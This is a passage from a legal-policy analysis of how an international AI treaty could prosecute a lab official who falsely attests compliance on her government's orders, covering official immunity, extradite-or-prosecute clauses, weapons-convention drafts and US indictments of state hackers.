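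### Can a lab employee be a state official?

Draft article 2 defines a state official as any individual who represents the state or who exercises state functions. *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) reports that the committee discussed whether this definition was too broad. Replacing "or who" with "and" would have limited it to people who do both, but the committee kept the original wording.

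That helps the technical chief, who doesn't represent her country but could argue that she exercises a state function whenever she signs, because telling treaty partners that a country is complying is normally a government's job. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments make the declarations. Her argument is stronger if a national law appoints her to sign or the ministry forwards the form as its own, and weaker if she signs as a company employee and sends the form straight to the treaty's inspectors.

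The technical chief must also show that signing was an official act, meaning one that an official performs in the exercise of state authority. Obeying a ministry may not be enough. Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions, but the Commission said in its 2022 commentary that this test did not seem generally applicable to immunity. On that reading, the state that ordered the false attestation could be responsible for it, while the technical chief, as a private employee, could still be prosecuted.

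This reading would preserve most of the deterrent, and prosecutors would surely argue for it. But a court might still decide that when a ministry secretly takes over a lab, the lab's senior staff become officials, whatever their contracts say.

### The nine crimes without immunity

The International Law Commission's draft article 6 lists crimes for which functional immunity does not apply. It was draft article 7 until the final edit, and much of the debate uses the old number. The 2022 version named genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. In 2025 the Commission's drafting committee added aggression, slavery and the slave trade.

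A false statement about a treaty is on no such list and doesn't resemble anything that is. It would be hard to add, perhaps more because it isn't grave enough than because too few states would support it. Eighteen states had asked for aggression to be included, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), but only Sierra Leone had suggested slavery and the slave trade in the governments' written comments. Slavery and the slave trade were still added, because states had long regarded them as among the worst things anyone can do. Few people would consider a false form as serious, even if the training run behind it was dangerous.

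The exceptions are in dispute. The Commission usually works by consensus, but on 28 April 2026 it had to take a recorded vote on this article, which was 23 to four in favour, with three abstentions. An earlier version passed in 2017 by 21 votes to eight, with one abstention. The count comes from *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, who attended as assistants to the Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, one of the article's leading opponents.

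Supporters say that national courts already try foreign officials for the worst crimes. Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the Chilean lawyer who led the Commission's final work on the topic, cited court practice in nine countries, including Germany, France, Argentina and the United States. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that functional immunity did not protect a former Afghan army officer from prosecution for war crimes. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) lists Austria, Chile, Spain and Ukraine among the governments that agree the exceptions are existing or emerging law.

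Opponents answer that a rule becomes customary international law only when states in general follow it because they think the law requires it. The same article lists Brazil, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States among the states that don't accept the exceptions as custom. It also discusses an objection by Mathias Forteau, a member of the Commission, that Grossman Guiloff didn't say in his report whether the defendants' home states had claimed immunity in the criminal cases he cited. If they hadn't, a conviction is weak evidence of how the court would have ruled on such a claim. Zagaynov counted 54 national delegations that had spoken on the Commission's draft article in the General Assembly's legal committee. Eight said it reflected custom, 15 said it didn't, and the other 31 took neither position.

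The opponents have the better argument about existing law. The vote doesn't settle what the law is, because a member could support the exceptions as a good new rule, as Mario Oyarzábal did. In *Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7* (2026), he approved of the article's balance between immunity and accountability but said he wasn't persuaded that state practice showed even a "discernible trend" towards the exceptions.

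Much then depended on the commentary, which explains to judges how to read each article. Fedorov and his co-authors expected courts to care whether it described the exceptions as existing law or as a proposal. Members of the International Law Commission worked on the commentary to this one article over four meetings in July and finished their report on 30 July (*Daily Bulletin*, 2026).

Russia attacked the result in October, when the General Assembly's legal committee took it up. Maxim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, said that the commentary relied on the practice of a few countries, and that their court rulings broke the law and were not evidence of a new rule. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026) reports that he also asked for a resolution giving governments several years before they return to the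 matter. Fedorov and his co-authors had expected the Assembly to note the articles and leave any treaty for later, so the likely outcome may be close to what Russia requested.

None of this justifies prosecuting the technical chief. Even the broadest view of existing law allows exceptions to immunity only for atrocities and wars of aggression. To try her, the forum state has to show that she has no immunity or that her government has waived it.

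### Claiming immunity and giving it up

Under the draft articles, the forum state decides whether immunity applies, following its own procedures and international law. It must normally notify the official's government before starting proceedings. It can delay if a warning would endanger the investigation, but must notify that government immediately once the official is in custody. If the technical chief counts as an official, the ministry will hear of her arrest almost at once, while her family is still in her home country.

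The ministry can then claim immunity for her, and should do so as soon as possible, preferably in writing. It can also waive immunity, but it can't withdraw a waiver. If it still denies the hidden run, claiming immunity would be as awkward as filing a brief in her defence, and may also make the state responsible for the lie.

The official's state could also ask the forum state to transfer the case. Draft article 14 lets the forum state suspend its proceedings while the official's state takes over, and resume them if that state doesn't pursue the case properly. This makes sense for a soldier whose government is willing to prosecute him, but after a state-directed violation it would return the signer to prosecutors who answer to the people who gave her the order. An AI agreement should rule out such transfers whenever there is evidence that the signer's government was involved.

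### Firms that work for a state, and their staff

American courts have repeatedly heard cases in which people or companies claimed a foreign state's immunity. Three of these cases show how much the outcome depends on who the defendant is.

In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), Somalis sued Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former prime minister of Somalia then living in Virginia, over torture and killings by the forces under his command. The US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the statute that protects foreign states, doesn't cover individual officials, whose immunity depends on older, judge-made rules. Under those rules, the State Department's opinion carries great weight. The department later told the trial court that Samantar had no immunity, partly because Somalia then had no recognised government that could claim it for him.

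In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, over an attack on about 1,400 users' phones. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and so shared their immunity under the same judge-made rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021). It held that the statute is the only source of immunity for companies and other entities, and that a private firm that isn't part of a foreign state gets none, whatever work it does for governments. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million.

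Halkbank is different because the Turkish state owns most of it. In 2019 US prosecutors charged the bank with helping Iran evade sanctions by moving about $20 billion in restricted funds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the statute gives no protection in criminal cases. It sent the bank's claim under the judge-made rules back to the Second Circuit, which rejected it in 2024 because the charges concerned commercial activity, not acts of government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal in October 2025.

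Two of these cases were civil suits, and the third had a bank as its defendant, so none of them settles what would happen to a signer. Under the NSO ruling, a private lab probably couldn't claim immunity through its government in an American court, but that reasoning covers entities. The technical chief, as an individual, would have to argue under the same rules as Samantar. If the state owned her lab, a prosecutor could use the Halkbank reasoning to argue that training large AI models is a commercial activity, since private companies do it every day. But the charge would concern the form she signed, and certifying compliance with a treaty is hardly a commercial activity.

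Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank, was in a situation closer to hers. US agents arrested him at a New York airport in March 2017. At his trial, the prosecution's main witness said that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, as prime minister, had approved the involvement of two other state banks in the scheme. Turkey's government denounced the case as a political plot. The jury convicted Atilla in January 2018, and he received a 32-month sentence. A foreign court can evidently imprison a senior employee of a state-owned firm for work that a witness links to the head of his government, at least when that government denies the allegations and the work resembles banking.

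### The better the proof of the order, the better the claim to immunity

A signer who hides her company's private fraud has no claim to functional immunity. If the ministry merely encouraged the hidden run, her claim is weak. If it took over the lab, set the budget and instructed her in writing to sign, she has a credible argument that she was exercising state authority. Functional immunity is therefore most likely to protect a signer when the state directed the violation, which is also when domestic prosecutors are no longer a threat to her.

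The best evidence that the signer knew about the run may be the ministry's order, but using it in court would also give her lawyers their main evidence for claiming immunity. Prosecutors would do better to prove her knowledge from engineering records and say as little about the ministry as they can. That might win the case, but it would conceal that the state ordered the breach, which is the fact other governments most want to establish.

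A ministry can easily strengthen a signer's claim to immunity in advance by giving her a part-time government post or passing a law that makes attestation a public duty. Accrediting her as a diplomat would be cruder but more powerful, because diplomatic immunity depends on a person's status and not on what the person was doing. Legal 500's *State And Diplomatic Immunity* (2026) reports that Kenya's High Court dismissed a claim over a road accident in 2026 because the defendant was married to a Swedish diplomat, even though the journey was private. A diplomat generally has this immunity only in the country that has accepted the posting and on the way there or back. To prevent these tactics, an agreement could bar signers from holding any government or diplomatic post.

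### Why prosecutors charge state hackers anyway

American indictments of foreign hackers often name the defendant's military unit, so they allege the facts that would support a claim of immunity. Immunity has rarely blocked these prosecutions, largely because most of the hackers stay out of reach of American courts and judges seldom hear the claim. A hacker's government also denies involvement in the attack, so it can't easily argue that he acted on its behalf. If he did appear in an American court, the judge would probably give weight to the US government's decision to prosecute him, as an appeals court did in 1997 in the case of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama.

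A state also has a legal argument for trying people who commit crimes on its territory. The Commission wrote in its 2017 commentary that functional immunity does not cover murder, espionage, sabotage or kidnapping committed on another state's territory without that state's consent. New Zealand acted on much the same principle after French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer. France admitted in September that its agents had acted on orders. In November two of them pleaded guilty to manslaughter in a New Zealand court, which sentenced them to ten years each.

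The territorial argument only partly fits a hacker who breaks into American computers from abroad, because he causes damage in the United States but never enters it. It fits the technical chief even less, because she signed at her own desk and only the form crossed a border. A prosecutor could say that the deceit took effect where foreign officials read the form, but a court would have to stretch the argument a long way to cover a document that her own government wanted sent.

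### How a treaty can displace immunity

The best-known example of a treaty overcoming functional immunity is the case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler from 1973 to 1990. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Chile claimed immunity for him as a former head of state. On 24 March 1999, six of the seven Law Lords who heard the case held that he had no immunity for torture allegedly committed after 8 December 1988. By that date Chile, Spain and the United Kingdom had all joined the UN Convention against Torture.

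The Convention doesn't mention immunity. The Law Lords gave different reasons for their decision, but several relied on the Convention's definition of torture, which requires the involvement of a public official or someone acting in an official capacity. The Convention also obliges its members to extradite or prosecute suspects on their territory. They reasoned that if official capacity gave suspects immunity abroad, foreign courts could almost never prosecute under the Convention, so states that accepted it couldn't have meant the immunity to survive. Lord Goff dissented. He thought a state could give up its immunity by treaty only in express words, and he found it implausible that so many governments had given it up without anyone mentioning it.

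The Pinochet reasoning probably wouldn't carry over to an AI agreement that made false attestation a crime. Only officials and people connected with them can commit torture as the Convention defines it, whereas executives of an entirely private firm can sign a false attestation. A court could therefore uphold the immunity of someone who signed for a state, and the offence would still apply to executives who lied without any state involvement. Drafters could get closer to the Pinochet reasoning by creating a separate offence of giving a false attestation on a government's instructions. That offence would make little sense if the instructions conferred immunity.

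An express waiver would be safer. The clause might read: "Each party irrevocably waives any immunity that a person who signs an attestation may have before the criminal courts of another party, for the offence of knowingly making a false attestation, even if that party ordered it." It should cover arrest, trial and sentence, because a government can waive immunity for part of a case and keep it for the rest. This is compatible with the Commission's draft articles, which require a waiver to be express and in writing. Fife reported that his committee avoided wording that might have limited waivers to a specific case. A government could then waive immunity years before any arrest, and couldn't withdraw the waiver if one of its own people was arrested.

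Vague clauses on immunity tend to lead to litigation. In 2023 the High Court of Australia held that Spain, by joining a 1965 convention on investment disputes, had given up its immunity from proceedings to recognise awards made under the convention. According to Legal 500, courts in several countries were still considering similar questions in 2026.

Drafters also shouldn't rely on a clause saying that official position is no excuse, because responsibility and immunity are separate matters. The statute of the new tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine provides that official position doesn't relieve an accused person, even a head of state, of responsibility. Dere (2026) points out in *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred* that the statute also contains a provision on immunity that seems to contradict this. That provision postpones the trial of a serving head of state, head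 of government or foreign minister. A clause ruling out the defence of orders, like those discussed in the previous section, would also leave the signer's immunity in place.

### Would governments agree to it?

The political climate in late 2026 is poor for foreign trials of state officials. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that respect for the immunities of state officials was "of paramount importance". Xinhua published the text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The Kremlin also released it, but the White House had not yet done so when The New Arab published *China, US, Russia issue 'peace declaration' after first summit*. Earlier that year, Russia and China had signed a joint declaration on officials' immunity, which Musikhin cited in his October speech.

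The United States went further in practice when it imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October, with the stated aim of shielding Americans from prosecution there. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) says that some of the court's member countries have since discussed exempting heads of state to satisfy Washington. The two governments that matter most to an AI agreement have therefore spent the past year defending the immunity that this clause would remove.

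Older practice is consistent with this. NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed abroad lets a host country try visiting soldiers for many crimes, such as an off-duty assault in a bar, but it gives the soldiers' own country the first right to try them for acts done on duty. An AI agreement that let a foreign court try someone who signed for a state would require governments to give up jurisdiction over official acts, which they were unwilling to do in the NATO agreement.

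Still, the clause is much narrower than the Commission's list. It covers one offence by a few named people, who can avoid all risk by telling the truth, and it doesn't apply to presidents or ministers. A government that intends to comply gives up little by accepting it. The serious worry is that a rival could abuse the clause by arresting a visiting scientist on a weak charge and questioning her about her lab. An agreement could reduce that risk by allowing prosecution only after the treaty's inspectors had found an undeclared run, provided that the accused government couldn't veto the finding.

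Some other safeguards would defeat the purpose. The Lieber Institute article suggests that a treaty on immunity could give one country's courts preference over another's and require governments to negotiate before anyone prosecutes. If an AI agreement gave the signer's home courts first claim on her case, the case would go to prosecutors in the state that gave the order, just as it would after a transfer. An optional protocol is the usual way to keep reluctant governments in a treaty, but a government that expects to cheat can decline to join the protocol.

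## Writing jurisdiction and a duty to extradite or prosecute into a treaty

The technical chief may have no immunity, either because her government waived it in advance or because the forum state's judges decide she was never an official. The forum state still needs a law that makes her lie a crime. It also needs a ground of jurisdiction, which is a connection to the lie that other states will accept as a reason for trying her.

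Countries usually punish people who lie to their own courts and officials, so a false form addressed to an international inspectorate could fall outside every national statute. The Rome Statute addresses the same problem with witnesses who might lie to the International Criminal Court. Article 70 requires each member to extend its laws against lying to its own courts to cover lies to the international court, but only those told on its territory or by its citizens.

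### Which states could claim the case without a treaty

Suppose the technical chief signs the form at her desk in her own country and sends it to an inspectorate with headquarters in Vienna, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the territorial principle, a state may try crimes committed on its soil. Her own country has the clearest claim on this ground, but that doesn't help when the same country directed the violation. Austria has the next best claim, because its criminal code places an offence both where the offender acted and where the result that defines the offence occurred. Austria's claim therefore depends on whether the crime is defined as causing the inspectorate to receive a false statement, which happens partly in Vienna, or only as making one, which she finished doing at her desk.

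The nationality principle lets a state try its own citizens for what they do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply their penal laws against prohibited activities to their citizens anywhere. Because AI labs employ many foreigners, a similar rule could be useful. It would let Canada prosecute a Canadian who signed a false attestation for a lab in the ordering state. But the ordering state can avoid this by choosing a signer who holds only its own citizenship.

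Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or interfere with its government. In *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968), an American appeal court upheld the conviction of a Canadian who had lied on a visa application at the US consulate in Montreal, even though she had completed the crime before she left Canada. A government that relied on the technical chief's form could argue that the chief had deceived it in much the same way. This argument is weaker than the case against Pizzarusso because she lied to an American official, whereas the chief lied to an international body. It would be stronger if the agreement required the chief to address the form to every member government as well.

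Universal jurisdiction requires no connection between the state and the crime. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, a guide to a proposed treaty on biological and chemical weapons, lists piracy, the slave trade, attacks on aircraft, genocide, war crimes and possibly some acts of terrorism as the crimes that qualify. A false compliance form falls well short of these crimes. The *Commentary* also finds little or no state practice that supports using this jurisdiction before the suspect has arrived in the country.

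So Austria would have a decent claim to jurisdiction, and governments that received the form would have an arguable one, provided that their own statutes covered the lie. None of them would have to act on its claim. If the technical chief changed planes in a country with no such statute, the police there probably wouldn't detain her.

### The duty to extradite or prosecute

Governments faced a similar problem with hijackers, who could choose a friendly place to land. The 1970 Hague Convention on the seizure of aircraft requires any member that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory to extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Many states refuse extradition for political offences, and negotiators considered but dropped a rule against treating hijacking as one. According to the *Commentary*, lawyers understand "without exception" to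 mean that a state that refuses extradition on political grounds must still send the case to its own prosecutors.

The Convention against Torture uses the same model, in four steps:

1. Under Article 5, each member gives its courts jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory or by its citizens, and over any suspect who is present and whom it does not extradite.
2. Under Article 6, it detains the suspect if the circumstances warrant, and immediately makes a preliminary inquiry into the facts.
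3. Under Article 7, if it does not extradite, it submits the case to its prosecutors, who decide as they would for any other serious offence.
4. Under Article 8, torture counts as an extraditable offence in every extradition treaty between members.

The last part of Article 5 would help most against the technical chief, because her presence would be enough to give the airport state jurisdiction. That state would need no connection with her lab, her citizenship or the inspectorate.

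The leading case on the duty to extradite or prosecute is *Belgium v. Senegal*, which the International Court of Justice decided in July 2012. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Senegal when he lost power. Victims filed a complaint against him in Dakar in 2000, but the courts there dismissed it because Senegalese law had never given them jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by a foreigner. Belgium issued an arrest warrant in 2005, asked Senegal several times to extradite him, and sued in 2009.

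The Court held that any state party to the Convention may sue another for breaching these duties, even if the breach did it no special injury. It also held that prosecution is an obligation and that extradition is an option that releases a state from it. The obligation arises even if nobody has requested extradition. Senegal should have begun its inquiry as soon as it had reason to suspect Habré, and neither lack of money nor the rulings of its own courts excused the delay. However, the duty to prosecute did not cover torture committed before the Convention took effect for Senegal in 1987. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison.

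This is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI agreement, with two reservations. First, Senegal risked no quarrel with Chad by trying Habré, because he was an exile and his successors there had waived his immunity. A state that arrested the technical chief would be confronting a government still in power. Second, the Court could hear the case only because Belgium and Senegal had both accepted its jurisdiction. The United States and China each opted out of the article that lets members of the Convention sue there. If they did the same in an AI agreement, neither could sue another member for letting the technical chief go, or be sued for doing so itself.

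### Two drafts that would have reached officials

The closest design is the Harvard Sussex draft on biological and chemical weapons. James Crawford, John Dugard, Philip Heymann, Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson prepared the version published in December 1998 with *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*. They modelled it on seven treaties, including those on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture. Of the seven, only the torture convention rules out superior orders as an excuse.

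Article I of the draft makes it an offence knowingly to develop, produce, keep or use the weapons, to help anyone else do so, or to order it. Article II excludes the defences of official capacity, superior orders and compliance with domestic law, but allows a defendant to show that she reasonably believed her conduct was permitted. The *Commentary* says this combination is meant to spare unwitting subordinates while holding people in authority responsible. A rule about responsibility doesn't by itself settle immunity, so the *Commentary* is too confident when it says Article II also removes any doubt that members may prosecute former heads of state and other officials. Serving heads of state and some senior officials would remain immune from prosecution until they left office.

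The draft is less clear about who must prosecute. Article V(2) requires each member to establish jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory whom it doesn't extradite, for all the offences in the draft. On the *Commentary*'s narrower reading, the article adds no new ground of jurisdiction, and a state with no other connection to the case has a duty to act only if somebody has used the weapons. A scientist who had only developed them could then pass through such a state safely.

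The difference would be crucial for AI, because a false attestation is much more like secret development than like an attack. An AI clause based on the Harvard Sussex text would need to state that a suspect's presence alone is enough for jurisdiction.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is broader and rougher. A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote it, and Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version with their *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (United Nations, 2008). It would make it a crime for individuals, "regardless of their position", to develop, test or keep nuclear weapons or to fund research on them. People would also have to report violations to an international agency, even if secrecy laws or their contracts forbade it. Someone in the technical chief's position would therefore breach the convention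 by keeping quiet, whether or not she had signed anything.

Its rules on trials work badly against a government that ordered the crime. If the suspect is at home, her own country tries her. If she is abroad, the state that finds her can try her, but it can also extradite her to the state where the crime took place, which ordered it. The fallback is the International Criminal Court, but only for crimes within its jurisdiction, which don't include building a nuclear weapon.

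### Why neither became law

The Harvard Sussex draft needed a group of governments to sponsor it, most likely at the UN General Assembly. The *Commentary*, whose figures date from 2008, names two governments that had publicly taken note of it. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to pass it to their capitals. That April, a British policy paper listed the idea among eleven measures against biological weapons, and in November the Foreign Office said it was ready to see the draft taken forward. Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* records a 2011 reprint of the draft but no treaty, and says international law still doesn't hold individuals criminally liable for what the two weapons conventions forbid.

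The nuclear draft had even less chance, because its most important members would have been the countries that owned the weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The treaty requires its members to use penal sanctions against violations by people under their jurisdiction, but even the governments most committed to a ban did not include a duty to extradite or prosecute.

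Governments were willing to criminalise such weapons in the hands of terrorists. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. The 2005 Nuclear Terrorism Convention includes a full duty to extradite or prosecute, but its Article 4 excludes what a state's military forces do in their official duties, insofar as other rules of international law govern it. An earlier treaty on terrorist bombings has a similar exclusion.

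There is a legitimate reason for this. Soldiers are already subject to the laws of war, and diplomats didn't want a treaty on terrorism to change those laws. But the other rules on building weapons mostly bind states and carry no punishment for individuals. The most likely explanation for the Harvard Sussex draft's failure is that it would have applied to governments' own employees, though the record doesn't prove this.

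Drafters of an AI agreement should not copy Article 4, which exempts the activities of military forces. The convention's definition of military forces includes people who support the armed forces under their formal command, control and responsibility. With a similar exemption in an AI agreement, a ministry could take the technical chief outside the agreement by putting her lab under a general.

### What the MIRI draft leaves to each government

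Scher's attestations are meant to support an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and prohibiting some research.

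Article IX of the proposal by Scher and colleagues leaves penalties for forbidden research to each member and gives foreign courts no role. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, reproduces the article with notes. Each member must create or empower an agency that punishes researchers and organisations, and must pass whatever statutes it needs to do so. The penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter. Elsewhere, the proposal relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects.

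This may be the most that the United States and China would accept, and the proposal depends on them to lead the coalition. It works against a rogue lab, but after a state-directed violation, the agency that can punish the technical chief is part of the government that told her to sign.

One of the notes on If Anyone Builds It goes further, suggesting that members explore extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Crimes against humanity are on the International Law Commission's list of exceptions to functional immunity, and under the Rome Statute, being ordered to commit them is never a defense. But the idea fits the people who build the system better than someone who signs an attestation about it. An amendment to the Rome Statute also wouldn't cover citizens of members that rejected it, and the United States and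 China aren't members.

### What an AI clause would need

Alongside the clauses on orders and immunity, an agreement would need six things.

1. The offence should be knowingly submitting a false attestation, or ordering someone to submit one, so that it reaches the minister as well. The Harvard Sussex drafters set no minimum quantity, because a threshold would have protected anyone who deliberately stayed just below it. A limit on training has to be a number, so the form should also cover a run that is one piece of a larger one.
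2. The mental element should be knowledge, including a deliberate effort not to find out. A defence of reasonable belief is fair, but a ministry's private assurance about a secret exemption shouldn't satisfy it. The form could say that the only valid exemptions are those the inspectorate has published.
3. The place of filing should be the inspectorate's headquarters, wherever the computer that receives the form happens to be. National courts normally can't seize an international organisation's archives, so the agreement should also oblige the inspectorate to give prosecutors the original.
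4. Jurisdiction should belong to the host of the inspectorate, the signer's own state and any member that finds her on its territory. The protective ground in the Harvard Sussex draft wouldn't do, because it requires an intent to harm or coerce a state, or to harm its people, and the technical chief may have had none.
5. The duty to act should follow the torture convention: detain, inquire, and prosecute unless another state takes the case. It should forbid extradition to the ordering state. The Harvard Sussex draft lets a member refuse extradition if it suspects that the request is meant to punish someone for her nationality or political opinions. That safeguard is worth keeping, since the member must still send the case to its own prosecutors.
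6. The limitation period should not start until the inspectorate has found the hidden run. The general limit for US federal crimes is five years, and a competent ministry might keep a secret for longer than that. Germany passed a law in 1993 confirming that the clock had stopped, for politically protected crimes in East Germany, while the Communist government was in power.

Under the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, someone who confesses to the agency before it learns of the violation from another source may escape punishment. This provision is also worth borrowing, because without something similar, a signer who has lied once has a strong reason to keep lying every quarter.

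### What the clause still wouldn't reach

Many countries, including China and Russia, refuse to extradite their own citizens. If the technical chief stays at home, the duty to extradite or prosecute requires the state that ordered the violation to submit the case to its own prosecutors. They can open a file, decide that the evidence is too weak and close it. The International Court of Justice accepted in *Belgium v. Senegal* that submitting a case need not lead to a trial, so other governments would have to prove that the decision was a sham.

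Extradition between other states usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. A Canadian court considered this requirement in the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom police arrested at Vancouver airport in December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of lying to a bank in Hong Kong about her company's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran, so the lie would have put the bank at no risk there. In May 2020 the judge ruled against her because the essence of the charge was fraud, which is a crime in both countries. An AI agreement can avoid this argument by giving every member the same offence. The *Commentary* also recommends a sentence of at least a year, because many states won't extradite for less.

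Some of the national laws that the *Commentary* surveys, including Austrian and Swiss provisions on crimes abroad, contain a related but more dangerous rule. They apply only if the act was also punishable where the suspect committed it. A state that ordered the violation could exploit this rule by exempting the lab from its own statute. The agreement should therefore make the law of the place where she signed irrelevant.

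No treaty wording can reach a suspect who never travels, because the duty to extradite or prosecute begins only when a member finds her on its territory. According to the *Commentary*, Denmark, France and the Netherlands don't open an investigation until then, by which time witnesses may have scattered. The treaty could let members collect evidence earlier.

But it could make her sign abroad. If the form were valid only when she signed it in person in Vienna, she would commit the whole offence on Austrian soil, and she would have to return every quarter. She would need to come as a witness rather than a delegate, because delegates to international organisations usually have immunity in the host country. The ministry could still send her until someone discovered the run, and then replace her. But each trip would put her within reach of the Austrian police when she couldn't be sure what the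 inspectors knew.

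## What foreign indictments of state hackers have achieved

The United States has tried more often than any other country to punish individuals for work that another state gave them. Its hacking indictments are therefore the best available test of whether the threat of punishment from abroad changes what such people do.

### Two counts of the charges

Hinck and Maurer listed the public US cases up to May 2019 in which prosecutors alleged that a foreign state was behind hacking or online influence operations. They also included cases where they had other grounds for suspecting a state. The list has 24 cases and 93 defendants. Seven cases concern Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Police had arrested only 6% of the defendants, which is five or six people, and the article identifies five.

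Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, used a stricter rule, keeping only indictments in which prosecutors explicitly described the hackers as government employees or as people working directly for them. That left 15 indictments between 2014 and 2021. It excluded the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Assad government, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company accused of interfering in the 2016 US election. By his classification, 11 of the 15 indictments name at least one government employee, usually a military or intelligence officer. Eight name contractors or other outsiders, so four name both. Machtiger classified the indictments alone, with nobody checking his work, and relied on what prosecutors alleged at the time.

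An arrest rate of 6% overstates the risk to someone deciding whether to take the work, because most state hackers are never charged. Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. Some of the 15 indictments he discusses cover several operations, but they can't cover most of the 155. When he wrote, prosecutors had charged nobody over the theft of security-clearance files on millions of US government employees, which he considers one of the most consequential state hacks.

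Countries other than the United States have rarely charged state hackers. Hinck and Maurer found no American ally that had brought charges openly blaming a state for hacking. Machtiger found that Germany had since issued a warrant for a Russian military hacker accused of breaking into its parliament's network. He also found that Swedish prosecutors had dropped a case against Russian military hackers explicitly because the hackers had acted for their government. An AI agreement that depended on many forum states would need most of them to be willing to prosecute people who had acted for a government.

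Neither count goes beyond 2021, though charges have continued. In March 2025, for example, US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and police officers, none of whom was in custody. Two extraditions in 2026, described below, add to the number of arrests, but determining whether the arrest rate has risen would require a complete list of the people charged since 2021.

### Serving officers mostly stay out of reach

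Going by Hinck and Maurer's descriptions, about 27 of the 93 defendants they cover were serving officers in a foreign army or intelligence service. None of the five people they identify as arrested was one of these officers.

In the first public case, in May 2014, U.S. prosecutors charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with stealing secrets from American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. As is typical in such cases, none of the five has stood trial in the United States.

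Evgenii Serebriakov came much closer to prosecution. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught him and three colleagues from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in a hotel car park in The Hague. Their rental car was full of equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the chemical weapons inspectorate next door. The Dutch seized the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow. The four had diplomatic passports, the American charges weren't ready, and Dutch officials said their own operation was a military one, not a police one.

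US prosecutors charged Serebriakov that October. In March 2023 *Wired* magazine reported that he had taken command of Sandworm, the GRU hacking unit known for its attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Being caught, expelled and publicly charged evidently did not end his career. Within the GRU, an American indictment may even count in an officer's favour, since it suggests he did something important.

Yanjun Xu's case shows that officers aren't completely safe from arrest. Xu worked for China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, and tried to obtain trade secrets from American aviation companies. In April 2018 he travelled to Belgium to meet a man he thought was a source, and Belgian police arrested him. Belgium extradited him in October, and in 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Hinck and Maurer mention the case but don't count him among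 their 93 defendants, because his charges didn't involve hacking. His job required him to travel, which most military hackers can avoid.

### Contractors and people with lives abroad

Hinck and Maurer describe five arrests, all outside the country the defendant had allegedly helped: one in Turkey, two in Canada, one in Germany and one in Los Angeles. If about 66 of the 93 defendants weren't serving officers, roughly 8% of that group had been arrested, compared with none of the officers. The numbers are too small for precise estimates, but the difference makes sense because officers have less reason to live abroad.

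Karim Baratov, a young Canadian, broke into email accounts for paying customers. After hacking Yahoo, two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, used him to get into the accounts of people they were interested in. Canadian police arrested him in March 2017, and in May 2018 an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His lawyers said he hadn't known he was working for the FSB. The two officers never came to trial in the United States.

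Baratov's case looks like a success for the prosecutors, and Hinck and Maurer cite it as an example of how charges can put a state's proxies in prison. But it is weak evidence about deterrence. If Baratov really didn't know who his customers were, he couldn't have weighed the risk of working for a state. The technical chief, by contrast, would know who had given her the order.

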